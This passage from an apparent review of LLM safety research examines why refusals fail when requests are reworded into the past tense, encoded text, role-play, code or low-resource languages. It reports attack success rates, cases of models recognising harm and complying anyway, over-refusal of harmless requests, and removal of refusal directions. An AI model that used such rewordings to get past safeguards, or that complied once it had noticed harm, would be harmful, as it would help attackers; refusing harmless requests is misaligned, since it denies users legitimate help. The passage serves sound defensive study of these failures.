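| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
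| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% |

Many of these requests concern milder harms, such as cheating in exams or tampering with an electricity meter, which is probably part of why the present-tense scores are low. The drop from present to past tense is more informative than any single figure in the table.

The future tense made the models Said and Sani tested safer, whereas it made those Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested in 2024 less safe. The results probably differ because the studies used different baselines. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared future-tense questions with direct commands, while Said and Sani's example of a present-tense request is already a question. In both studies, models were less safe with the past tense than with the future tense.

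For the leading closed models released in 2026, the effect of tense appears to be unmeasured.

### Do questions about history deserve an answer?

Changing the tense of a request can change its meaning as well as its wording. Someone who asks how smugglers hid whisky during Prohibition is probably curious about Prohibition, and could find the answer in any library. If a topic calls for caution when the user wants to do something, but for an answer when they want to know what other people did, then part of the change is concept shift, and some of the responses counted as failures are correct.

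The first reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, gave roughly this justification. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found harmful-answer rates of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, using the GPT-4 judge. When the models gave harmful answers, they often acknowledged in their reasoning summaries that the request might be harmful, then treated it as a historical reference and answered anyway. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the answer.

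The answers were also less specific. For example, when the original request was for a harmful article, the models sometimes gave general information about how to write one. The second judge put both models at 50%, and the researchers say that many of the answers would be less useful to an attacker.

Two of OpenAI's examples show how much the answers can differ. One question asked about effective tactics for promoting racism. When it was put in the past tense, both Claude models listed segregation laws, pseudoscience and biased textbooks. OpenAI presents this as a failure, but most of the list could come from a school history book. In the other example, a restaurant owner wanted to deceive a health inspector. Asked how restaurants had done this in the past, o4-mini described how to forge the records and tamper with the meters, which would have given the user what they wanted.

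The change in meaning therefore explains some of the drop in refusals, but probably not most of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's judges compared each answer with the original harmful request, so an answer didn't count as harmful just for addressing the historical question. Even the stricter judge found that GPT-4o had given specific harmful details for 65% of the requests. In the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, present-tense questions, which have nothing to do with history, raised failures from 0% to 38%.

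The objection does make the repair harder to evaluate. If some past-tense questions deserve answers, a harmful-answer rate of zero doesn't show that training has worked, because a model that refused every question about the history of crime would get the same score. The tests would also need harmless historical questions and a way to tell a general account from usable instructions.

### Same topic, different request

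*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, September 2026) suggests another way to understand these results. The study mainly tested whether refusing a large request makes a model more likely to grant a smaller one. A follow-up experiment, more relevant here, kept the topic the same and changed the deliverable (what the user wanted to receive).

Jordan started with requests that six commercial models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. These requests were for usable content, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A model rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and Jordan submitted each new version four times. In 263 cases, the tested model answered all four times. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 such cases would have been expected.

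On these requests, refusal depended on more than the topic. The models would explain a subject but were more likely to refuse to produce something a person could use. That is a more sensible rule than avoiding the subject altogether. The repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have moved toward avoidance when it began to decline harmless requests on sensitive topics.

The same rule could help explain the past-tense failures. Turning "write a guide" into "how did people do this?" changes what is requested from a document to an explanation. For many harmful topics this offers little protection, because a detailed explanation of how people made a weapon is itself a set of instructions. But when the harm lies in the finished text, an explanation is a poor substitute. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar pattern, in which their rewordings worked almost every time for hacking and fraud, less often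 for harassment and disinformation, and sometimes failed when the request was for something specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. They attribute the difference between categories to telltale words, which are more common in requests for harassment, but the change from a document to an explanation would also account for it.

Jordan's experiment can't settle the matter because it left out the clearly harmful requests, which matter most here. It also had no comparison group of requests that a model had reworded without changing the deliverable, so some of the effect could come from the new wording alone. A better test would ask for the same harmful document in the present and past tenses, and separately ask for a document and an explanation in the same tense. If refusals dropped only when the deliverable changed, the models would be applying a reasonable rule too literally.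 If refusals also dropped when only the tense changed, it would be much harder to argue that the models had judged the request at all.

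## Rewritten text: the ability carries over and the refusal does not

Putting a request in the past tense can change what the user is asking for, which makes some of those failures hard to interpret. Rewriting a request by a fixed, reversible rule avoids this problem because anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. The rewritten request means the same thing and deserves the same response, so this is covariate shift without concept shift.

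*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered requests they refused in plain English when the requests were encoded in this way. It proposes two explanations for such failures. One is competing objectives, where a prompt puts a model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe. The other is mismatched generalisation, where "safety training fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read an unusual format without being trained on any refusals in it.

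Mismatched generalisation is essentially the domain-adaptation account under another name, and researchers still use it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates it in terms of the kinds of language a model's training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting because it uses relatively little data. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, and might make it worse, unless developers extended safety training to more domains.

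Testing this hypothesis requires measuring how well the model does ordinary work in a format, as well as counting its harmful answers there. A model that can't read the format gives no harmful answers in it, so the count alone would make it look perfectly safe.

### Ability and refusal in the same text

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured both ability and refusal. They rewrote text using a reversible, mechanical rule that made it unlike ordinary language without turning it into a puzzle. They taught each model to work in the rewritten text, either by fine-tuning it or by putting worked examples in the prompt. They then tested it on ordinary tasks and harmful requests, each in original and rewritten form.

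The ordinary tasks came from three public tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). An answer to a harmful request counted as harmful only if two judge models both rated its harm at least 3 out of 5. Each test had 100 items, and the figures average three runs. The table shows results for the fine-tuned models, with the original form first and the rewritten form second.

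| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7% / 53.0% | 89.0% / 90.0% | 83.0% / 88.0% | 13.3% / 74.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.0% / 37.0% | 57.3% / 72.3% | 63.3% / 64.3% | 3.7% / 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 36.7% / 28.0% | 78.7% / 65.0% | 54.7% / 55.3% | 18.7% / 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% / 40.0% | 75.0% / 68.3% | 75.0% / 4.7% | 3.7% / 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3% / 29.0% | 75.0% / 68.7% | 52.7% / 54.0% | 80.3% / 78.0% |

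GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its ability in rewritten text, but its harmful-answer rate rose by 61 points. The judges seem to have been reliable here. In a set of 100 rewritten requests, they counted 75 harmful answers and a human annotator counted 73.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini answered none of the harmful requests in ordinary English and scored 79.3% on MMLU. Afterwards it answered 13.3% of them and scored 62.7%. The damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain the gap between the two forms, because the same fine-tuned model was tested on both.

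Two of the models are exceptions. Mistral-7B already answered about 80% of harmful requests in ordinary English, so its refusal rate could not fall much further. Qwen2.5-7B solved almost no mathematics problems in rewritten text, so it may no longer have understood the text.

A closer comparison makes that unlikely. Li and colleagues wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, such as a request for an article on protecting endangered species instead of trafficking them. Qwen completed 85.3% of the twins in the original form and 83.7% in the rewritten form. Across the four models they tested this way, the success rate on the twins fell by at most 4.4 points, while the harmful-answer rate rose by 51 to 64 points. This is better evidence than the school tests because both sets of requests call for the same kind of writing.

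The effect also appeared without any change to a model's weights. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's harmful-answer rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while none of its three task scores fell by more than 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose much less, from 0% to 12%. Larger open models did no better than small ones. After fine-tuning, Llama3-70B answered 2% of harmful requests in the original form and 63% in the rewritten form. An unusual style can have a similar effect even in ordinary language. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to about 10% of harmful prompts in prose and 47% of the same prompts in verse.

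### Practice on harmless text

These figures are hard to interpret because a tenth of the training examples in the main experiments were harmful requests with harmful answers, all in rewritten form. We would expect a model trained on such examples to comply with harmful requests in that format.

Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Llama3-8B with harmless examples only. The model's harmful-answer rate was 1.7% in the original form and 40.3% in the rewritten form. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the rate in the rewritten form was 79.7%. The harmful examples explain much of the main results, but learning to do ordinary tasks in the new format was enough to produce a gap of almost 39 points.

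The model refused even less often than the 40.3% suggests. In one run of the harmless-only version, it complied with 41% of the harmful rewritten requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear answers to the other 49%. Compliance didn't always produce anything dangerous, though. One supposed script for a scam, from a Llama3-8B model, is a few circular sentences about a person who wants to explore a new attack. The harmful-answer rate for a small model like this is better evidence of what it will attempt than of what it could help someone do.

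With only harmless examples in the prompt, Gemini's rate was 11% instead of 43%. Claude 4 Sonnet's was 28%, more than twice its rate when some of the examples were harmful. Perhaps the harmful examples made the danger easier for Claude to detect, but nobody has tested this. The gap was also much smaller in three-turn conversations, where the harmless-only Llama gave harmful answers 12.7% of the time in the original form and 15.3% in the rewritten form.

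The attempts at repair support the domain-adaptation account, which predicts that examples from the target domain, here rewritten text, should help more than examples from the source domain, ordinary English. Adding refusals in ordinary English to Llama's training lowered the rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests only from 40.3% to 38.3%. Adding the same refusals in rewritten form lowered it to 8.3%, with no loss on the ordinary tasks. However, those tasks are school questions, which don't test whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did after its past-tense repair.

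Another experiment fits the account less well. Li and colleagues trained a version of Llama to write out each request in plain English before responding to it. They gave it no extra examples of refusals, yet it gave harmful answers to only 14.3% of requests in rewritten text. The model could still refuse these requests if it first put them into a form it was used to refusing.

The same experiment exposes a flaw in the main design, where models wrote out the ordinary questions in English but not the harmful requests. That difference could have created the gap. But when the researchers used the English step for neither, Llama's harmful-answer rate was 41.3%, about the same as before.

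They also corrupted the rewritten text to see when the effect would disappear. Deleting enough of the symbols brought both the task scores and the harmful answers close to zero, as expected when a model can no longer read its input. When they inserted stray symbols instead, at the 30% noise level, the model scored 1% or less on all three school tests but still gave harmful answers to 45% of the harmful requests. In a human check, it also gave coherent answers to 28% of the harmless twins. The model could apparently follow the gist of a request after losing the details needed for an exact answer, so a low test score doesn't guarantee that a model is too confused to give harmful answers.

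Other conduct weakened along with refusal. In rewritten text, GPT-4.1 mini sided with the user's stated opinion over the reference answer in 70.3% of cases, up from 56.0%. It also chose a stereotyped answer to 28.7% of questions that gave no grounds for choosing anyone, up from 7.3%. Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same way. Both models had seen harmful examples in rewritten form, so these results can't show whether harmless practice alone would have been enough to cause the changes.

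Some later commercial models avoided the problem by not engaging with the rewritten requests. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the harmful ones and refused 70% in plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty messages, which Li and colleagues attribute to filtering by the provider. Blocking a whole format is an effective defence, but it doesn't extend the model's judgement about harm to that format, and it can also block harmless requests.

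### The refusal direction

A model that answers a harmful rewritten request may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. The answer alone can't show which happened, so researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how to find refusal in these numbers. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through a chat model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

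r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

If the two averages were (5, 1) and (2, 1), the difference would be (3, 0), so the averages would differ only in the first number. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. The researchers subtracted the averages at each layer and at each token position just after the request, and kept the difference that best controlled refusal on a fresh set of requests.

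This worked in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Researchers have since compared refusal directions across languages and found that the signal is weaker when models use tools.

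The method can't establish whether the direction represents the harm in a request, the decision to refuse, or some mixture. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so a direction representing any of the three could separate the two groups.

### A separate signal for harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes markers that the chat format adds after the request.

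At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the whole input, the activations grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request resembled the harmless requests that the model answered.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting averages at the earlier point. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two were nearly unrelated. Yet adding either direction made a model refuse harmless requests. To show that the two directions did different things, the researchers needed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different answers.

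They called it the reply-inversion test, and it works like this:

1. Take a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and ask the model whether it could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. It replies "No".
2. Add the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. The reply changes to "Certainly".
3. Add the refusal direction instead. The reply generally stays "No".
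4. Take a harmful request, to which the model replies "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

In an ordinary conversation, "Certainly" usually begins a helpful answer and "No" a refusal. The test swaps them, so the model has to answer "Certainly" to report harm. The harmfulness direction does not simply make refusing words more likely, because it would then have produced "No" in the second step. The refusal direction leads to "No" in both cases, even when that answer means a harmful request is harmless.

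Some readers objected that "No" in this test is an answer, not a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal and may be misnamed. Zhao and colleagues claim only that it triggers tokens with the meaning of refusal.

The objection doesn't affect the result about harmfulness, but it makes refusal look shallower. If the direction mostly controls a habit of producing certain words, a model could have a strong refusal signal without any tendency to avoid harm.

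The harm signal also seems more robust than the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get past a model's refusals lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harm signal largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector for harmful requests. On the model Qwen2, it caught 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content.

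### Is the harm signal present in rewritten text?

Li and colleagues looked for the harm signal in their adapted Llama models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate harmful requests in ordinary English from their harmless counterparts, then applied the same probes to rewritten requests. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

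In the middle layers, the probes scored about 99% on ordinary English and about 80% on rewritten text. In the early layers, they did no better than guessing on rewritten text. The models' activations on rewritten text therefore contained information about harm, but it appeared in later layers and less distinctly than with ordinary English.

The researchers then replaced some of the activations for a harmful rewritten request with those from the same request in English. In the model trained only on harmless examples, this cut harmful answers from 52% to 2%. They conclude that the rewritten text activates the model's usual safety processing too weakly. This is plausible, but the English activations also carry everything else the model computes from the English version, so the experiment can't show that the harm signal specifically was what was missing.

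Both explanations seem partly right for these models. The rewriting weakened the signal for harm but did not erase it, and the remaining signal was often too weak to produce a refusal.

### Coupling harm to refusal

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal directions in five families of models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma), both while the model read a request and over the first 32 tokens of its answer. In every family, the two directions were separate during the answer, and each resembled its counterpart from the reading stage. The separation during reading was less consistent. It was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen, but a closer analysis of Qwen in the same study found the two directions nearly unrelated in most layers, so that part of the replication is uncertain.

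They also compared three ways of disguising a harmful request, using Llama-3.1-8B. While the model processed the request, role-play left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Paraphrase suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Putting the request into computer code suppressed both, so the request looked much like a harmless one. Once the model began to answer, the harm signal returned strongly for role-play and paraphrase, and more weakly for code. A model can therefore fail to detect the harm in a request and detect it only in its own answer, after it has begun to comply.

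The model answered paraphrased prompts even though the refusal signal was active, which doesn't fit the idea that the refusal direction works like a switch. Either the signal was too weak to matter, or something else also affects whether the model refuses.

HARC, which stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, is a fine-tuning method that tries to make the two signals rise together. Let p_harm and p_ref be the strengths of the two signals, measured as cosines, and let m be a target strength. On a harmful request, the training penalty is

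max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref).

Suppose m is 0.3, and a model's harm signal is 0.5 but its refusal signal is only 0.1. The first part of the penalty is zero and the second is 0.2, so training pushes the refusal signal up. On a harmless request, the penalty applies to any positive value of either signal. Chua and colleagues also apply these penalties while the model answers, to catch harm it missed while reading the request. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless ones.

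The name "coupling" slightly overstates the connection, since the formula raises each signal separately and has no term that links them. The method still worked well. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, showing average harmful-answer rates over four kinds of disguised request and refusals on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
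|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Over-refusal | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning increased over-refusal, as the past-tense repair had, while HARC improved both measures. Some of HARC's advantage in over-refusal may come from the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, rather than from the two signals. Ordinary fine-tuning had no such term.

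HARC helped least with requests written as code. The harmful-answer rate on these fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% for the 8B Llama model and from 41.7% to 34.0% for Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing signal, and a request in code produces almost none. It did better on Llama-3.1-70B, where the rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. That model started out almost twice as vulnerable to code as the 8B version, much as Wei and colleagues had feared in 2023. HARC also has limited value for openly released models, because people who can retrain a model can undo it fairly easily.

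### Knowledge that goes unused

When a model does badly in a new subject, it usually lacks knowledge. RoBERTa had been trained on too few computer science papers, and training it on more improved its scores. The Llama model that learned to work in rewritten text had a different problem. It seldom refused harmful requests in that form, even though it could interpret them, refused nearly all of them in English, and had activations that contained some information about their harm.

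The bound from domain adaptation still applies, because it concerns a model's behavior, not its knowledge. By its measure, rewritten text is far from the English training data. Defenders of the account can also point out that converting unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones is a sensible way to adapt a model to a new domain, and that writing the request out in English does this.

But the account is little help in choosing a remedy, because it treats every failure in a new domain as a shortage of relevant examples. Llama refused more often when it restated the request in English, and HARC reduced failures largely by strengthening signals that the models already had. Neither method needed example refusals in the new form. Requests written as code are closer to an ordinary domain gap, since they produce little harm signal in the model, which probably has to learn what harm looks like in code.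 Developers could check for a harm signal before choosing a remedy.

The role-play results also make it hard to argue that the models had a disposition to avoid harm and merely failed to recognise when it applied. That explanation works for code, where the harm signal was nearly absent, but in role-play the signal was strong from the start and the model helped anyway. A person who sees that a favour would hurt somebody and does it regardless gets little credit for noticing, because a disposition to avoid harm includes acting on what one notices.

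## Refusal across languages

Refusing translated requests is the safety problem closest to ordinary domain adaptation, because translation is a plain case of covariate shift and developers can list the languages in advance. Failures also affect people who aren't trying to trick the model, since people who write to a chatbot in Hausa usually do so because they speak it.

### How far English safety training carries

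In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. With high-resource languages the figure stayed below 15%. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, and conclude that a gap persists. *The Language Barrier* (2024) tested translating the training examples too, as a remedy. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this mainly helped with languages that the models had already learned well in pretraining.

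GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gap varies widely among recent open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages, along with harmless counterparts to measure over-refusal.

| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
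| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo looked perfectly safe in English but was the worst of the six in translation, while Llama did worst in English. Gemma also did worse in English on the first set of requests, but on a second set its rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. The translations changed some of the harmful details as well as the language, so language may not explain the whole difference. GPT-OSS-20B achieved its low rate partly by refusing almost a third of the requests labeled harmless, though safety experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of those labels.

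Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports much larger gaps for West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. These figures are rough because there were only 14 requests per language. The English requests were also blunt, while the others referred to kings, folklore or traditional medicine, so the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of framing. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases, so it could mistake a refusal written in Yoruba for an answer.

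Distance between languages seems to affect transfer, as the domain-adaptation account predicts. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Training in English alone did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm.

### One refusal direction in many languages

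The refusal direction is the direction in a model's activations that separates refused requests from answered ones. If models learned to refuse separately in each language, this direction should differ between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 14 languages.

They first measured how often three models answered 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 14% on average, but it answered 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

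They then removed the English refusal direction while models processed requests in other languages, and the models mostly stopped refusing. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect, raising harmful-answer rates to around 90% or more. Adding a direction had the opposite effect. The English one cut Gemma-2 9B's harmful-answer rate to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

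These results are hard to reconcile with a separate refusal habit for each language. The models seem to use one mechanism for refusing, including when requests are in German or Thai.

Wang and colleagues argue that in some languages the models separate harmful requests poorly from harmless ones, so the harmful requests often fail to trigger the refusal mechanism. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group, harmful or harmless, with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama the score was 0.50 for English, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.22 for German.

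The scores explain the difference between English and the other languages better than the differences among those languages. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, above German, although the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group sits too close to the harmless requests. They may be right, but then we can't tell from the score alone which languages are unsafe.

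### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with three more such languages. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

High starting rates make the experiment hard to read. If the model already answers 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, removing a direction can add at most 8 points, so a direction that works perfectly will seem to do little. A useless direction will also leave the rate at 92%, which looks like success to anyone who sees only the final figure. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by asking what share of the remaining room the removal used up:

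Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

Removing the English direction raised the Tajik rate from 92.0% to 99.1%. That is 7.1 points out of a possible 8, so Δ is 0.89. Removing the Tajik direction left the rate at 92.0%, so Δ is 0. The table gives Δ for every pairing.

| Direction taken from | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
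| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in every language, and the Belarusian one worked in most. Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is a little strong, since the Tajik direction produced 63% of the possible change in refusal in Belarusian and 30% in English.

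The Bashkir and Tajik columns are also uncertain. The model refused only about 46 of the 572 requests in Tajik, so a few changed answers would shift Δ a lot. The 0.13 for the Belarusian direction on Bashkir requests is consistent with no effect. The negative figures mean that removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often.

Another reason for caution about the weak directions is that the method needs harmful requests that the model tends to refuse, and there are very few of these in Bashkir. A poor Bashkir direction may therefore result from the shortage of refusals and be only weak evidence of why the model so rarely refuses in Bashkir.

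Adding the English direction, a more informative test, cut the rate from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model could refuse many of these requests once the direction was added. But adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, so this doesn't show that Qwen could tell which Tajik requests were harmful. The results also come from one model and from machine translations, which Ivanova checked through related languages such as Russian and Farsi.

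### Misunderstanding, missing the harm, or ignoring it

When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in another language, it may not have understood the request, may have understood it without recognizing that it was harmful, or may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. The evidence suggests that all three happen, and each calls for a different remedy.

Models sometimes fail to refuse a harmful request because they don't understand the language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers read what four small models wrote in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In Twi, one model copied the prompt and inserted Bible verses, and Qwen 2.5 produced badly corrupted Amharic script. Such answers wouldn't help anyone commit a crime, but they can inflate the measured danger. Ivanova counted every response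 that wasn't a refusal as compliance. By this measure, the model complied with 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, but a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16%.

A model's poor understanding can still hurt people who ask harmless questions. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-OSS-20B, asked in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for humans. Refusal training wouldn't fix that, because the model lacked knowledge.

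More training text in the language, the natural remedy, can make refusals worse. Lemofouet and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safety even when all the data is harmless. Training Llama on harmless tasks in rewritten text had a similar effect.

Other failures happen in languages that the model handles well enough. Oppong and colleagues describe a grammatical, coherent Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly and then, in the same language, answered a harmful request unsafely.

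Did the model register the harm in such cases? Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English signal survived in each African language. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language, r_lang, in the same way as a refusal direction, and compared it with the English one, r_en:

retained signal = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en).

If the English direction is (3, 0) and the Swahili difference is (0.6, 2), the retained signal is 1.8 / 9, or 20%. In practice it was below 10%, and sometimes negative, in 11 of 12 model-language pairs. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Llama also refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

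The low figures suggest that the models often failed to detect the harm, as do the silhouette scores in Ivanova's study, which fell from 0.36 in English to 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. But neither measurement separates detecting harm from deciding to refuse, so a weak signal could also come from a model that detected the harm and didn't act on it. The signal may also be in other layers. In Bashkir, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was most similar to the English one in layers after the one Ivanova used for the main comparison.

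Oppong and colleagues also argue that the models understood the harmful requests, because literal translations and culturally adapted versions produced very similar activations. This is weak evidence. Both versions are in the same language and on the same topic, so a model that understood only the topic would probably produce similar activations too.

There is less evidence of models that register the harm and comply anyway, but some of it is quite direct. In one example from Miao and colleagues, a user asked in Korean for malicious code. The model replied that it did not recommend creating any, then said it would explain the steps. Mistral may have done something similar in Swahili. A probe trained to detect harmful requests in English gave higher readings on harmful Swahili requests, although the retained refusal signal was −7%. This would be good evidence if the readings were not also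 higher on harmless Swahili requests. Otherwise, the probe may just be reacting to Swahili.

The Twi and Amharic failures look mostly like misunderstanding. In the Korean failure, the model seems to have detected the harm but not refused, and the Swahili failures could be a mixture of the two. Zhao and colleagues found a separate harmfulness direction in English. A better test would measure that direction in each language and include harmless requests of the same kind to check that the model understands them. Without such a test, it is too early to say which cause is most common.

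### Repairs

Adding examples in the target languages reduces harmful answers but can make models worse in other ways. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on refusals and helpful answers in many languages, then applied DPO. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-answer rate across 60 languages fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while over-refusal rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Olmo-3-7B's harmful-answer rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Both models also got worse at school mathematics, with Llama's score dropping from 84.0 to 68.5.

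Miao and colleagues tried to do less damage by changing less of the model. They looked for neurons (single units of the network) that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then traced which of these neurons work together from one layer to the next, and called the resulting chains safety pathways. English shared some of these pathways with each of the other languages. When the researchers disabled the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B, its rate of harmful answers to translated requests rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Disabling the same number of random pathways left the rate at 32.3%. This independently supports the idea that languages share a mechanism for refusing.

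The repair was to train only the English safety pathways, under 1% of the model's parameters, on English safety examples and their translations. The table shows harmful-answer rates for Llama-3.1-8B, including results for *MPO* (2025), an earlier method that measures how strongly a model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones in English and trains it to match that preference in other languages.

| Method | Bengali | Swahili |
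|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| *MPO* | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| Shared safety pathways | 2.1% | 1.4% |

On a second test, the repaired model still answered 10.8% of harmful requests in Bengali and 5.7% in Swahili. When Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B's pathways on English examples alone, the model answered 23.4% of the requests in that test, compared with 8.3% when they included translations.

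Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, need no answers in the target languages at all, only translated requests. Their method trains the model to represent a request in the same way in every language. It works as follows:

1. Translate each training request into the other languages and run all the versions through the model.
2. Take one vector of activations for each version, scale it to length 1, and put the vectors side by side in a matrix.
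3. Calculate the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the vectors spread along different directions. If they all point the same way, only σ₁ is above zero.
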